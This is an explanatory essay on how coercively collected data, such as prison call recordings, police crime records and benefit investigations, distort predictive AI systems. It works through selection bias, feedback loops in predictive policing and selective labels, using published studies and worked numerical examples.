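# Coercively collected data and the reliability of AI systems trained on it

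## What coercively collected data is and how it reaches a model

Coercively collected data is information about people who could not freely refuse to provide it, or who had reason to fear what the holder would do with it. Common examples are police files, tax returns, benefit claims and recordings of prison phone calls. Governments and companies now train artificial intelligence (AI) systems on such records to predict who will commit a crime, cheat on a benefit or fail to repay a loan. The people in the records often have something to hide, and the officials who compile them look in some places and not in others. The reliability of the resulting models depends on how these conditions affect the data.

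In 2023 Securus Technologies, an American company that runs phone, video and messaging services for prisons and jails, began building AI tools from its archive of prisoners' calls. According to Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*, Securus built one model from seven years of calls in Texas prisons, and during 2025 it was piloting a broader one at sites it refused to name. The tools can analyse calls, texts and emails, and flag suspicious passages for human agents, who decide whether to act. Kevin Elder, the company's president, said the aim was to notice when crimes are "being thought about or contemplated".

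A spoken call has to become text before a computer can do much with it. Securus Technologies sells Word Alert, which transcribes calls and video sessions and alerts investigators when chosen keywords turn up. Its Investigator Pro uses voice recognition to identify the speaker. It is unclear whether these products feed the newer models, but they show that a call is archived as a transcript with a name attached.

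The archive holds the voices of prisoners and the people they call. For *You Gotta Watch What You Say* (2021), Owens, Cobb and Cranor interviewed 16 relatives of prisoners, who had to accept surveillance to talk to their family members in prison. The archive also includes recordings of lawyers, although the law protects what they say to clients. The New York City Department of Investigation, the city's corruption watchdog, advised the jails to warn lawyers against taking conference or third-party calls from prisoners, because the system would record them.

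Prisoners are told that the phone company records their calls, but they probably do not know that it may train a model on the recordings, as Prison Phone Justice points out. Those who refuse to be recorded cannot phone home. Eiger, Migineishvili and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 former prisoners and 5 relatives in the Puget Sound region of Washington State for *The System Will Choose Security Over Humanity Every Time*. One former prisoner told them, "You give consent by being there." Prisoners also cannot choose another phone company, because the prison picks the vendor, and Securus and its rival ViaPath together hold an estimated 80 percent or more of the market.

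Securus's public statements about accuracy consist mostly of counts of successes. *From Data to Decisions* (Lust and Sankaran, 2026), an article sponsored by Securus and written by two executives of the company and its parent, credits "tools like these" with more than 1,000 verified leads in a year and a part in recovering nearly 200 missing children. According to Scripps News' *AI is now screening prison communications to forecast crimes*, Securus gave no specific examples of how AI had contributed to its successes. Securus Technologies (2025) also gave no accuracy figure when it announced OMNILens, an investigation platform with "behavioral pattern recognition". A count of verified leads can't establish accuracy without the total number of alerts, since a thousand good leads could come from two thousand alerts or from two million.

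### Where the definition draws the line

Data are coercively collected when the people they describe could not freely refuse, or had reason to fear how someone would use the data. Coercion matters for a model's reliability mainly when people know or suspect that they are being recorded and have something to lose from what is recorded, because they then have both the opportunity and a motive to distort the data. If either condition is missing, the collection may still be unjust, but people have little reason to distort the data.

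Accounts from former prisoners are good evidence that people on prison calls know they are monitored and worry about it. They told Eiger and colleagues that a message with the wrong thing in it might arrive late or never, and one was still monitoring their own internet searches after release. The researchers found these 17 people through advocacy groups and then through one another. Their accounts don't show how many callers change what they say, or by how much.

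Other cases are harder to place.

A compulsory tax return is a clear example of coercively collected data because the law requires it, filers know who will read it, and most entries can cost them money. This pressure doesn't make every entry equally unreliable. Filers can misreport cash income much more easily than wages that their employer also reports.

A census is compulsory in many countries too, so it meets the refusal test, but the compulsion alone does little harm to the data because most households lose nothing by answering truthfully. People's beliefs about confidentiality matter more than the legal protections, since a family that suspects the police will see who lives in the house has a great deal to lose by answering truthfully.

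Licence-plate cameras record every driver, and nearly all of them have no reason to care. A driver with an outstanding warrant does. So one dataset can be coercive for a few of the people in it and harmless for the rest, and if the police are training a model to find wanted drivers, the few are the ones who matter. (Some people react on principle. Smart (2021), in *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning*, describes a shop selling clothes that trigger plate readers and feed them junk.)

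When a loan app demands access to a borrower's phone, tapping "allow" looks like consent, but that consent is free only if the borrower has alternatives. Someone with a salary and a bank can refuse, while someone no bank will serve cannot, so the second borrower's data are coerced. Either borrower can tidy up the phone before granting access if they know the lender scores what is on it.

The reliability of answers on a benefit form can change once people learn that agencies pass such information to immigration officers, as the US tax agency did with some taxpayers' addresses in 2025. Before they learn this, applicants have a motive to misreport their income but not their address. Afterward, new applicants have a motive to misreport both, or to stop applying. A model trained on the earlier forms will make errors on the later ones, even though the wording of the form is the same.

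Something similar is under way in immigration detention. Manríquez (2026) reports in *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, has asked vendors about building voice profiles from calls already in its archives, including the voices of people who answered on the outside. Kimery (2026) writes in *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers* that the plan would link those voices to video analysis and detention records. Callers can only guard against uses they foresee, so many may have watched what they said, but few would have thought to disguise their voices.

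Public posts that a company scrapes without the writers' knowledge are taken without consent, but they are not coercively collected. Nobody forced or frightened the writers, so they wrote what they would have written anyway. Conversely, a borrower's phone log can be coerced even if the borrower signed a consent form. Some data is both coerced and used without consent. The Securus calls were recorded under coercion, and callers who never heard about the AI did not consent to having their calls used to train it.

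Coerced data also differ from merely biased data in that their error changes depending on how the data are used. If a prison uses recorded calls to start punishing people for a certain word, callers stop saying it, and later recordings become less reliable. A health survey that volunteers fill in at a library will reach too many retired people whatever the researchers do with the answers, so they only need to measure that bias once to correct it.

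### How records become a model

A predictive model is a mathematical function that takes in facts about a case and outputs a prediction. Developers fit it to past examples, called training data. Each example has features, which are the recorded facts the model takes in, and a label, which is the recorded outcome it should predict. For a prison call, the features might be the transcript, the number dialled and the caller's housing block, and the label might be whether an investigator marked the call as suspicious. Developers repeatedly compare the model's predictions with the labels and adjust its internal settings to reduce the error. They keep some examples aside as test data, to check whether the patterns hold for cases not used in the fitting.

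The ground truth is what actually happened, in this case whether a caller was planning a crime. No field in the archive records this. The investigator's mark is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for an unrecorded one, and the model can only learn to predict that mark.

Some models need no labels at first. Elder spoke of pointing a large language model at the archive, and such models do most of their learning by repeatedly predicting the next word of a text. A model trained this way would learn directly from the transcripts, including any guarded or coded phrasing. Data also enter once a model is in use. Smart notes that the model takes in new records to make its predictions, and that developers may periodically replace it with one retrained on the latest data.

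A false positive is a harmless case that a model flags, and a false negative is a real case that it misses. Eiger and colleagues report that Verus, a call-monitoring system from the Texas company LEO Technologies, flagged conversations containing the Spanish word for "lawyer". Looking for a lawyer is not a crime, so if the aim was to find crimes, those flags were false positives.

False positives and false negatives hurt different people, so a single accuracy figure can mislead. Michigan's prison department planned to begin testing a new prisoner classification system on December 1, 2026, and said the system would make predictions of violence about 30 percent more accurate. According to Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, the announcement did not explain how the department had calculated this figure. A false positive could put a peaceful man at a higher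 security level, with less access to job training and classes, while a false negative could leave a violent man moving freely among other prisoners. A 30 percent improvement might mean fewer of both errors, or fewer of one and more of the other.

The base rate, the share of cases that truly have the trait, matters at least as much as the error rates. Suppose a system screens a million calls, of which one in a thousand concerns a planned crime. It detects 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.

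| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 calls about a planned crime | 900 | 100 |
| 999,000 harmless calls | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The system classifies 99 percent of calls correctly, but only about 8 percent of the 10,890 calls it flags concern a crime. A system that never flagged anything would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

Crimes and threats seem to be rare in prison communications, though nobody can measure their rate directly. The Japan Times (2021) reported that in Suffolk County, New York, Verus monitored more than 2.5 million calls in about a year and produced 96 "actionable intelligence reports", or about one per 26,000 calls. That count includes only what staff thought worth writing up, so it omits crimes that nobody noticed, and one report may draw on many calls. An executive at ViaPath Technologies said that only a small percentage of messages indicate a threat, and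 put the company's traffic for 2025 at over 700 million messages. If a tool wrongly flagged one harmless message in a hundred at that volume, staff would face roughly seven million false alerts a year.

### Errors that more data cannot average out

Records contain mistakes, many of which do little damage. A clerk mistypes a date, or transcription software gets a word wrong on a bad line. Errors like these are random, so they largely cancel out over many records. A systematic error skews records in the same direction each time, so collecting more of them doesn't cancel it out.

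Suppose 10 percent of the calls in a prison concern contraband, and callers disguise half of those so well that no listener notices. The record will then show about 5 percent. An estimate from a sample of *n* recorded calls will also have random error, typically about √(0.05 × 0.95 / *n*), which is 2.2 percentage points for 100 calls, 0.2 for 10,000 and 0.02 for a million. The 5-point gap between the record and the truth stays the same. The expected squared error of an estimate is bias² + variance, and only the variance shrinks as *n* grows, so a larger sample makes an analyst more confident in a figure that is still about half the true one.

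Some callers presumably disguise their talk better than others. An experienced smuggler will hide things better than a frightened newcomer, so the model learns how newcomers talk and predicts with increasing confidence that smugglers in general talk that way. If all callers disguised their talk equally well, the model might still rank calls sensibly, and one correction factor would fix the total.

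Three distortions produce most of the systematic error in coerced data. Selection means the record covers only the places, people or events that the authority chose to look at. Evasion means people stay out of the record, for example by not filing, not answering or not reporting. Falsification means the people recorded, or officials, put something untrue or staged into it. Smart separates resistance aimed at a model's data from resistance aimed at the model itself, and divides the first kind into withholding data and altering it. Withholding corresponds to evasion, and altering corresponds to falsification by the people recorded. Selection doesn't depend on how those people react, because the collector decides what to record.

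A single record can be affected by falsification, evasion and selection. Imagine an entry in a prison phone system with a personal identification number (PIN), a date, four minutes of talk about a cousin's wedding, and the label "suspicious". The caller falsified his identity by using the PIN of a man in Block C, whom he had bullied into handing it over. Vendors treat this as an ordinary problem. *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior vice president of LEO Technologies saying that codes and phones can be "shared, coerced, or swapped". The caller also evaded monitoring by arranging a drug delivery with his brother on a smuggled mobile phone, so the transcript doesn't include it. Selection affected which calls were checked. An investigator listened to this one only because there had been a fight in Block C that week, and marked it suspicious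 because the wedding talk sounded rehearsed. Nobody listened to the calls from Block A, which went into the training data with the label "no concern".

A model trained on enough entries like this one will rate Block C as dangerous and Block A as quiet, attribute a stranger's conversation to the PIN's owner, and miss the delivery. LEO's remedy is voice recognition, on the theory that prisoners cannot swap voices as they swap PINs. It might well identify the caller correctly, but the drugs would still be missing from the transcript, and Block A would still look quiet.

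## Selection by patrol: crime records that follow the police

Like the investigator in the prison blocks, police officers spend more time in some districts than in others, and their files mostly describe the districts where they spend the most time. Place-based crime prediction, often called predictive policing, uses those files to forecast where crime will happen next. A program divides the map into small squares and scores each one for the coming shift. Officers then patrol the highest-scoring squares, known as hot spots, when they are not answering calls.

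Much of the research concerns one American product, PredPol, because its developers published the formula. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give the expected rate of incidents in square *n* at time *t* as

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the square's long-run rate, and the sum runs over its past incidents, at times tᵢ. Each incident raises the rate for a while, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. θ is the average number of further incidents each incident sets off, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. With θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1 per day, a burglary yesterday adds about 0.027 expected incidents today, one a week ago adds 0.015, and one a month ago adds 0.0015. The program needs only the type, place and time of past incidents, and its founders described it as race-neutral.

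An "incident" in this formula is an entry in a police database, and an offence can become an entry in two ways. Either someone reports it and the police write it down, or an officer comes across it. If few offences come in by both routes, then

recorded incidents ≈ offences × (reporting rate × recording rate + discovery rate)

All three rates can differ between neighbourhoods with the same amount of crime. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in Kensington, where the police readily accepted complaints from middle-class residents and tended to reject those from the white working class, while people in racially mixed areas were less willing to complain. According to the same paper, victims and witnesses supply about 80 percent of reported crimes, and police on the scene about 6 percent. These shares depend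 heavily on the offence. Neither party to a drug sale is likely to phone the police, so recorded drug sales are largely those that officers discover, which depend on where they patrol.

### Two districts with the same crime

Suppose North and South each have 50 street drug deals a day. A patrol notices one deal in 50, so it records one deal a day on average, whichever district it works in. Over the past few weeks North has had 11 patrols and South 9, perhaps because the police station is in North, so the police have recorded 11 deals in North and 9 in South. The department now has ten patrols a day and sends all of them to the district with more recorded deals.

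| | Patrols to North | Patrols to South | Total recorded, North | Total recorded, South | North's share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 11 | 9 | 55% |
| Day 1 | 10 | 0 | 21 | 9 | 70% |
| Day 2 | 10 | 0 | 31 | 9 | 78% |
| Day 3 | 10 | 0 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| Day 10 | 10 | 0 | 111 | 9 | 93% |
| Day 30 | 10 | 0 | 311 | 9 | 97% |

After a month, the files show about 35 times as much dealing in North as in South, although the two districts are identical. This is a feedback loop because the prediction determines where officers collect data, and those data then confirm the prediction. The record gets worse over time because South never gets another patrol.

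A more cautious department might split its patrols in proportion to recorded crime. North would then get 5.5 patrols a day on average and South 4.5, and North's expected share would stay at 55 percent indefinitely. The loop would no longer magnify the original imbalance, but nothing would correct it.

The department could correct the skew in its crime records if it had kept a log of its patrols. North's 311 recorded deals came from 311 patrols and South's 9 came from 9, so both districts had one recorded deal per patrol.

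### The urn model

Under the proportional rule, chance also matters, since a patrol may find two deals one day and none the next. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the long-run effect by treating the police database as an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball stands for an incident recorded in district A and each black ball for one in district B. Every day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the only officer to the district it stands for. If the officer discovers an incident there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

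When the two districts have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value. Whatever the shared crime rate, that value follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with 11 red and 9 black, the long-run share of patrols going to A will average 55 percent, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every share is equally likely.

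The urn model does worse when the rates are unequal. If an officer finds crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, then in the limit every patrol goes to B, although B has only 52 percent of the crime. B's lead grows because more black balls in the urn send more patrols to B, which adds more black balls. B supplies 52.4 percent of the new balls when the urn is half black, and 54.8 percent when it is 52.4 percent black.

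The urn can take a very long time to approach that limit. If it keeps every ball, B's count grows roughly as A's count to the power 1.1, so an urn that started with one ball of each colour would need trillions of incidents before 95 percent of its balls were black. Real systems train on a recent window of data, and discarding older data speeds this up. Ensign and colleagues therefore simulated an urn in which each ball had a 1 percent chance of being removed each day, using figures for drug use in Oakland, California. For the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents, patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would have sent 56.7 percent of officers to the first area, but over a simulated 1,000 days the urn moved towards sending all of them there.

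Their correction discards some of the incidents that officers discover. If the program sends police to A 90 percent of the time and to B 10 percent of the time, the department discards 90 percent of the incidents officers discover in A and 10 percent of those they discover in B. When the crime rates are equal, both districts then add incidents to the record at the same pace, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. Statisticians similarly give less weight to people who were more likely to be selected for a survey.

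Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on PredPol itself, in 300 simulated years of patrols. Without the correction, the predicted split varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right value. The corrected predictions were still noisy but hovered around the right split. But the method works only if patrols involve some chance. A department that always sends its officers to the top-scoring squares discovers nothing in the others, and incidents that nobody found can't be reweighted.

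Reports from the public weaken the loop, because they come in whether or not a patrol is nearby. In the urn model A's long-run share of patrols, *x*, solves

Δx² − (Δ + R)x + w_r r_A = 0

where Δ = w_d(d_B − d_A) and R = w_r(r_A + r_B). The *d*s are the rates at which officers discover incidents in the two districts, the *r*s are the rates at which residents report them, and w_d and w_r are the weights on each kind. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that the answer is still wrong. But the size of the error depends a great deal on the mix. For the two Oakland areas, equal weights give *x* ≈ 60 percent instead of 56.7. If officers discovered only about 6 percent of the recorded incidents, *x* would be about 57 percent, which is nearly right. So the loop is a serious problem for drug arrests and a minor one for burglaries, as long as the public's reports reflect the true amount of crime.

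### Drug arrests in Oakland

The Oakland figures came from an earlier test of what PredPol would do with drug records. Checking whether such records are skewed requires an estimate of drug crime that doesn't come from the police. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, made one by combining a 2011 national health survey that asked people about drug use with a synthetic population, a set of invented residents who match the real city's demographics. This gave an estimated number of drug users for each square of the map.

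Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, apart from differences in population, but drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and along International Boulevard. These two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as elsewhere.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police drug records to see which squares it would have flagged on each day of 2011. It mostly flagged squares where the police had already made many arrests. Black residents would have been targeted at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested that the two groups used drugs at about the same rate. To test for a feedback loop, they assumed that police find more crime where they look harder, and added 20 percent more recorded crimes wherever the program sent officers. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and untargeted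 squares then widened steadily.

The comparison assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live, a premise Lum states in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Some people don't, and dealers may work a few busy corners that police concerned about open street dealing would have reason to visit. Some survey respondents probably also hid their drug use, though they had far more reason to hide it from the police. These objections could explain part of the 200-fold gap in arrests but are unlikely to explain all of it. The 20 percent figure was an assumption, so the simulation shows how a feedback loop would work but doesn't measure how strong it was in Oakland.

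### The defence: victims' reports

Companies that sold these systems replied that Lum and Isaac had run the algorithm on the wrong data. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) describe and then answer this reply in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. PredPol said it used neither arrests nor drug offences. Azavea, which created the rival product HunchLab, said its models covered property and violent crime and relied on victims' reports. Any feedback loop in such data would draw police towards places where residents were asking for them.

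In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2020) planned patrols in Pittsburgh using records of serious violent crime, because they reasoned that people report such crimes whether or not an officer is around. According to Akpinar and colleagues, some 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to only four arrests. Patrols that make so few arrests add very little to the crime record.

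The most direct test took place in Los Angeles between November 2011 and January 2013. Officers in three police divisions received a daily map of 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square. A random draw decided whether PredPol's algorithm or a human crime analyst had chosen the boxes, and the officers did not know which. Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference between algorithm days and analyst days in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested.

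Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days. The researchers attributed this to the algorithm choosing places with more crime, and arrests per recorded crime support that explanation. That rate hardly changed in the Southwest division (10.3 percent on the analyst's days and 10.7 on the algorithm's). It fell from 7.0 to 5.6 percent in North Hollywood, which was not a significant change, and from 14.9 to 8.5 percent in Foothill.

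Two of the three researchers were co-founders and directors of PredPol, but the trial's design limits its conclusions more than their conflict of interest does. The trial compared the algorithm with analysts who presumably worked from much the same police files, so a skew in those files would have affected both. The crime counts in the arrests-per-crime figure also come from police records. And because algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random, the algorithm's inputs on any morning included incidents from both, which makes it hard to detect a slow feedback loop caused by the algorithm alone. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether arrests were already biased, or whether officers stopped and searched more people without arresting them. The trial is decent evidence that, over several months, the algorithm did not make the racial mix of arrests worse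 than human analysts did.

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied ordinary use of PredPol in an unnamed American jurisdiction of over a million people. In November 2019 the police there added two kinds of burglary to the program's inputs, which changed the boxes that officers received. The software kept computing the old boxes without sending them to anyone, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers had on their maps with similar boxes that they never saw.

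Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes when the boxes appeared on officers' maps, and there were signs that recorded traffic incidents rose. Arrests of white people for serious violent crimes fell, but arrests of Black people for these crimes did not fall in the same way. There was weaker evidence that arrests of Black people in traffic incidents rose.

The direction of the feedback loop depends on the type of crime. A patrol that prevents a burglary lowers the square's count, so the program soon sends officers elsewhere. A patrol that writes up traffic offences raises the count, and a program that used traffic data would send officers back. The burglary record is distorted too, since a square's count can be low only because officers were parked there.

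### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

The vendors' reply assumes that victims in different places report crime at similar rates. They often don't, partly because some fear the police. Akpinar and colleagues studied how this affects a hot-spot model that uses no arrest data. They chose Bogotá because its chamber of commerce had surveyed about 10,000 residents and published, for each of 19 districts, how many had been victims of crime and how many of those had told the police. In the first half of 2014, 5 to 18 percent of respondents had been victims, depending on the district, and 13 to 33 percent of those victims had reported the crime.

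They simulated six years of crime in the city at the surveyed rates and deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported. They then trained two copies of a PredPol-style model, one on all the simulated crime and the other only on reported crime. Each model picked 50 one-square-kilometre hot spots on each of 189 test days. Because the models assumed the same kind of process that generated the crime, almost any error had to come from the missing reports. Two large districts show the effect.

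| | Usaquén | Kennedy |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who were victims in six months | 18% | 13% |
| Victims who told the police | 13% | 28% |
| Residents whose crime reached the police | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| Predicted hot spots, as a share of the true number | 20.4% | 126.1% |

Usaquén had more victims per resident but looked safer in the records, and the model found only a fifth of its hot spots. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15 percent of victims reported, a square needed 2.7 times as much true crime to become a hot spot as in Kennedy. A much simpler model, which only averages recent crime in each square, made similar mistakes, so the formula did not cause them. Neither did a feedback loop, since the simulation included no patrols.

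In the simulation, dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district close to the truth. But the corrected predictions often put hot spots in the wrong squares within a district, because the same correction applied to every square there. A proper correction would need a reporting rate for each square kilometre, which would mean separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. Victim surveys also tend to record where victims live, while patrols need to know where the crime happened.

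Cities without such surveys can still look for unusual patterns in their own crime records. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) matches areas with similar crime records and flags those whose reporting pattern stands out from their peers. The paper states that an unusual pattern is not an estimate of missing crime. Comparing similar areas will not reveal underreporting that they all share.

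It is also hard to predict which neighbourhoods will be worse off. In one American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44 percent of assaults by Black offenders on Black victims, compared with 25 to 33 percent of assaults between other racial pairs. A model trained on victims' reports could therefore send too many officers to a Black neighbourhood or too few, depending on the city and the crime.

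### Plainfield and Baltimore

None of the simulations shows how well a deployed system predicted crime. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 predictions that PredPol, since renamed Geolitica, made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February 25 and December 18, 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, under half a percent, matched a later reported crime of the predicted type. The success rate was 0.6 percent for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1 percent for burglary.

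The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) left out every box that an officer had visited, because if nothing happens there, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the officer scared someone off. Only Plainfield supplied enough data on officers' visits to allow the check, so the test covers one town and only the boxes that officers there did not visit.

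The half-percent figure shows that the predictions were of little use to an officer deciding where to park, but it doesn't show that the algorithm learned nothing. Most boxes are quiet on most shifts, even in high-crime areas. If a random box in Plainfield had a matching crime on one shift in 2,000, a rate of one in 250 would be eight times better than chance, and The Markup's headline figure doesn't include that comparison. Unreported crimes also count as failures. The check is even less informative about Plainfield's least trusting neighbourhoods, where a correct prediction would be more likely to be counted as a failure.

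Geolitica has closed. WIRED reported in September 2023 that the company would shut down at the end of that year and that SoundThinking, which sells gunshot sensors, was taking over parts of the business.

Newer work complicates the findings from Oakland. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore, where the police began using predictive tools around 2018. They compared PredPol with ordinary hot-spot policing, which they modelled by smoothing a month or a year of past incidents into a heat map. They ran each program in eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the types of crime, and whether the data included victims' reports or only crimes that officers detected. An officer in the right neighbourhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting a crime, so two officers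 had a 75 percent chance.

PredPol detected the most crime in seven of the eight settings, and in six settings it had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in police share relative to crime. But in all eight, its allocation of officers across neighbourhoods grew more uneven over the 300 days, and on most measures its bias grew faster than the heat maps' bias. Its racial gap in police share, not adjusted for crime, held steady or narrowed in half the settings.

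The direction of the drift also surprised the researchers. When the program used only aggravated assaults, its patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods, as in Oakland. When it used all crime types, they mostly drifted towards white ones. Some gaps narrowed because patrols began in neighbourhoods of one group and drifted towards the other. Semsar and colleagues warn that in a longer run the gap might close and then reverse.

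The study treated the police's recorded crimes as all the crime there was and gave every neighbourhood the same 40 percent chance of reporting, so it could not capture the unequal reporting that caused the damage in Bogotá. It is better evidence about what a feedback loop adds to a record than about whether the record was right to begin with, and "fairer" in its results means fairer relative to police files. It also left out deterrence, which Jabri found in practice.

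### What is in use now, and the move to scoring people

Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) report in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* that police use of AI is growing in the United Kingdom and elsewhere. It is hard to know exactly which forces use which tools, because police don't have to use Britain's public register of algorithmic tools, and by 2025 it had only two police entries. Jorgensen and colleagues brought together 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to rate 13 uses of AI. All three groups that rated hot-spot mapping called it a medium risk, acceptable in specific settings with rigorous checks. All four that rated risk scores for individuals called them unacceptable.

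Predictions about individuals are nevertheless in use, and some are based on where a person has been. In November 2025 the Associated Press reported that the US Border Patrol was monitoring drivers across the country, well beyond the border, through cameras that log licence plates. An algorithm flags vehicles by their origin, destination and route. Agents may then tip off local police, who stop the driver for something like speeding or an air freshener hanging from the mirror.

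The same selection problem can arise when agents look for smugglers on the roads. If the suspicious driving patterns come from past seizures, they describe smugglers who used roads that agents were already watching. They leave out smugglers who used unwatched roads, and they may match innocent drivers, such as a furniture salesman who often drives a watched road.

Courts and prisons use a more established kind of individual score, the risk assessment instrument, which estimates the chance that a person will commit another crime. Judges and parole boards may consult it when deciding whom to release. The label in the training data is usually a new arrest, because nobody has a record of new offences. If two people each have a 30 percent chance of reoffending, but police arrest offenders half the time in one person's city and a fifth of the time in the other's, their chances of a new arrest are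 15 percent and 6 percent. A model that estimates these arrest chances perfectly would rate the first person two and a half times as dangerous as the second.

Developers often respond by predicting only arrests for violent crime, because they believe police have less discretion over those. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this belief by comparing how often police arrested Black and white offenders in records of violent incidents from American police forces. The size and even the direction of the racial gap changed with the characteristics of the crime, and arrest rates varied widely between places and types of offence. Arrests for violent crime are therefore an unreliable measure of violent offending, though they are not skewed against the same group everywhere.

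Those police records leave out violence that nobody reported. A 2024 follow-up by Fogliato and colleagues combined police records for 2006 to 2015 with estimates of unreported crime from a national victim survey. Counting the unreported crimes significantly lowered the likelihood of arrest. Incidents with white offenders led to an arrest somewhat more often than those with Black offenders, but the gap was mostly small after adjusting for unreported crimes and the type of incident. For a risk score, the low arrest rate may matter more than the racial gap. A person labeled "no new arrest" may have stopped offending or may not have been caught, and the model learns to treat the two alike.

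## Selection by suspicion: outcomes known only for people who were checked

Most benefit claimants have no fraud label, whereas every released prisoner gets a label of some kind, even though "no new arrest" can mean two things. An agency finds out whether a claimant broke the rules only by investigating, and it investigates a small minority, usually because something about them looked suspicious.

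Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone observes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) sets out the problem using the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will come back for a hearing only if a judge releases that defendant. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points out that medical researchers have long known a closely related problem as verification bias. If only patients who already look ill get the definitive test, estimates of how well a cheaper test works will be wrong.

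An agency that investigates once, trains a model once and never updates it still has selective labels, even without a feedback loop like the one in the North and South example. The missing outcomes are also easier to see than in police records, because the agency has a file on every claimant it did not investigate, while the police have no list of the drug deals they missed. They become invisible only if a developer fills the blanks with "no breach", as with the prison calls that nobody listened to.

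### What 200 investigations can establish

Suppose an agency has 1,000 claimants, investigates 200 and finds 40 in breach of the rules. If none of the other 800 broke a rule, the true rate is 40 in 1,000, or 4 percent. If all of them did, it is 840 in 1,000, or 84 percent. The data fit every rate in between. With Y = 1 for a breach and Z = 1 for an investigation,

P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) × P(Z = 1) + P(Y = 1 | Z = 0) × P(Z = 0)

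The agency knows every term except P(Y = 1 | Z = 0), the breach rate among people it did not investigate, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Because the agency did not investigate 80% of claimants, the range of possible overall breach rates is 80 percentage points wide. An agency ten times as large, with the same proportions, would get the same range.

Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the 800 claimants who were not investigated. Suppose the files also record whose paperwork was incomplete. Of 250 claimants with missing documents, the agency investigated 150 and found 36 in breach (24 percent). Of 750 with complete documents, it investigated 50 and found 4 in breach (8 percent).

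| Assumption about the 800 | Breach rate among all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 4% to 84% |
| They break the rules no more often than the 200 | 4% to 20% |
| In each paperwork group, they break the rules between half and twice as often as those investigated | 8% to 20% |
| In each paperwork group, they break the rules exactly as often as those investigated | 12% |
| They break the rules exactly as often as the 200 | 20% |

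The last assumption is safe only if the agency picked its 200 at random.

We can often reasonably assume that people who were not investigated are no more likely to have the outcome than people who were, and this narrows the range of possible rates. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) used this assumption early in the pandemic, when health services mostly tested people with symptoms or known contacts. Illinois had tested about half a percent of its population by April 6, 2020, so the test results alone were compatible with almost any infection rate. Assuming that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones, and allowing for infections that the tests missed, put the rate between 0.1 and 51.7 percent. That range is still very wide, but it rules out almost half of the possible rates.

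The assumption is less reliable for benefit fraud because claimants, unlike viruses, can respond to suspicion. If investigators target messy paperwork, a careful cheat will submit perfect paperwork, and the uninvestigated group may then have a higher rate of fraud than the investigated one. The calculation also assumes that the investigators' findings are correct. If 16 of the 160 claimants they cleared had hidden a breach, the range of 4 to 20 percent would become 5.6 to 28 percent.

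The 12 percent figure assumes that, among people with the same recorded facts, whether the agency investigated someone gives no further information about whether they broke a rule. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that it can give exact answers about a model's accuracy and fairness where the data alone give only a range. The assumption fails if a caseworker acted on something that isn't in the file, such as a neighbour's tip or a nervous manner. The people investigated would then be more likely to have broken a rule than others with the same paperwork, and 12 percent would be too high.

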